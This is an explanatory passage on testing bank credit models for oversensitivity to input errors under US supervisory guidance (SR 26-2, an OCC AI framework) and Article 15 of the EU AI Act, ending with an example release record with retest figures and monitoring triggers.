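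For ordinary credit models, the stronger objection is that the agencies could have had flexibility without deleting the passage on sensitivity. The passage applied only where appropriate and prescribed no budget, method or limit. If examiners enforced it too rigidly, the new sentence about supervisory criticism would have solved that problem by itself. Perturbation tests also take little effort for a model with a few dozen inputs. They find faults that comparing predictions with outcomes can miss, because a few regions where predictions change sharply may hardly affect average accuracy.

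The deletion matters most for models that a bank buys. A vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank can still change an input and observe the output. The 2011 guidance therefore suggested that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis for these models. SR 26-2 recommends understanding a vendor's model and monitoring its results, but does not mention sensitivity analysis.

Large banks already have staff and software for these tests, so they will probably continue them. A bank setting up its first programme with only the new text to work from is more likely to leave them out. According to ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, flexibility makes it more important that a bank can explain and defend its choices. A bank that drops sensitivity tests should therefore be able to explain how else it would detect a jagged response.

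### The OCC's framework for newer AI

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap in guidance for generative and agentic AI with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. A simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

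Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank may consider under the framework, including the effect on customers and whether a decision is reversible. These factors are closer to a severity estimate than materiality is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, so a bank that follows the framework would look at the tail of its perturbation results as well as the mean. The framework creates no requirements for banks, and the OCC regards SR 26-2 as the main source of principles for non-generative models, but a bank could still sensibly apply the same factors to its credit models.

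### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

By contrast, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or sort emergency patients by urgency. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, which seems to cover input errors such as a mistyped income or a miscounted breathing rate.

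Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, so a design like the aircraft system that falls back on a stored table could help a provider comply. Its separate cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attacks, and providers must, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, including adversarial examples, and against tampering with training data. A provider may therefore need an average-case test with realistic errors for the robustness requirement and a worst-case test for the cybersecurity one.

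The article sets no pass mark. IBM describes the act as requiring "robustness and accuracy thresholds", but the provider has to choose them. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose, then test the system against them before release. The lender's limit of 0.5 per cent could be one of these thresholds, but the lender would have to justify it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

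These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. Amendments made in 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A lender that releases a credit model today therefore doesn't yet have to comply with Article 15. A later repair could bring the model under the act, which covers a private company's older systems once their design changes significantly after the starting date.

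Delays in the supporting standards were a main reason for the postponement. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on accuracy and robustness, but their work on the AI Act fell well behind schedule. Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to use its own evidence to show that its system has an appropriate level of robustness.

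ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, can supply some of the methods. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, such as the proofs for the aircraft networks, and ISO and IEC have been preparing a third part on statistical methods. The series sets no general limit on acceptable sensitivity, and an international standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance unless the EU adopts and lists it. Because the series is written for neural networks, a lender with boosted trees could use its vocabulary and statistical approach but would need other methods for a proof.

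### The release record

Whichever rules apply, the lender needs a record that lets someone else check the decision. The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. The EU act requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The record of oversensitivity tests should also be detailed enough for another tester to repeat the perturbations.

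The retest should use new applicants. The developers used the original test records to find the unstable regions and design the repairs, so good results on those records may not carry over to others. The tester should draw new errors at the rates and sizes that staff measured, and test the whole process, including the staff check in region B. The tester should also search for new unstable regions, because a repair can move the instability elsewhere.

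Suppose errors flip 30 decisions among 10,000 new records. The rate is 0.30 per cent, and the lender can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.41 per cent, so the model meets the limit of 0.5 per cent. If the lender had tested only 1,000 records and found three flips, the rate would be the same, but the 95 per cent upper bound would be about 0.8 per cent, and the lender would have to test more records before releasing the model.

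The table shows what the lender's completed record might contain.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Budget and its justification | Bills changed by up to $50 and incomes by up to 8%. These ranges cover 95% of the errors that staff found by checking records against original documents. |
| Regions found | A, B and C, each described by ranges of the inputs. The search used 300 random perturbations per applicant, so it may have missed jumps that fewer than 1% of perturbations trigger. |
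| Severity before repair | 440 decisions a year (0.88%), costing the lender $242,000 and applicants $286,000. The costs per decision are estimates. |
| Repair | A: constraint on the latest bill, which reduces the share of applicants at risk from 4% to 1%. B: no refusal until staff verify income. C: none, because it is within the limits. |
| Retest on fresh data | 30 flips in 10,000 new records, upper bound 0.41%, no new region above the cost limit. |
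| Remaining limits | About 155 flips a year, 90 of them in region C. Not tested against deliberate manipulation. Not approved for business loans. |
| Monitoring triggers | More than 2% of applicants in region B; errors in more than 4% of records in region C; any change to the model or the application form; 12 months since the last test. |

Each trigger should be tied to a change that would invalidate the decision. Errors in 3 per cent of region C's records cost applicants $34,000 a year, and that cost would reach the $50,000 limit at an error rate of about 4.4 per cent. A trigger at 4 per cent gives the lender a little time to act. The trigger for region B is based on how many incomes staff can verify. If twice as many applicants fell in that region, staff would have to make 1,000 checks a year and might start to skip some.

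Overrides, cases where staff reject the model's answer, can also show that a model needs revision, and the 2011 guidance often treated a high override rate as a sign of this. Orrick notes that the 2026 text no longer covers overrides in detail, but a lender can still count them by region. If loan officers often reverse refusals in a region that passed the test, either the perturbation budget is too small or the officers have information about these applicants that the model lacks.

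The record should also name the person who approved the release and anyone who objected. SR 26-2 puts less emphasis than its predecessor on a separate reporting line for validators, but it still calls for reviewers with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. If the developers alone set the limits, run the retest and approve the result, a reader of the record can't tell whether they chose the limits before or after seeing the figures. A simple remedy is to have someone outside the development team sign and date the limits before testing begins.
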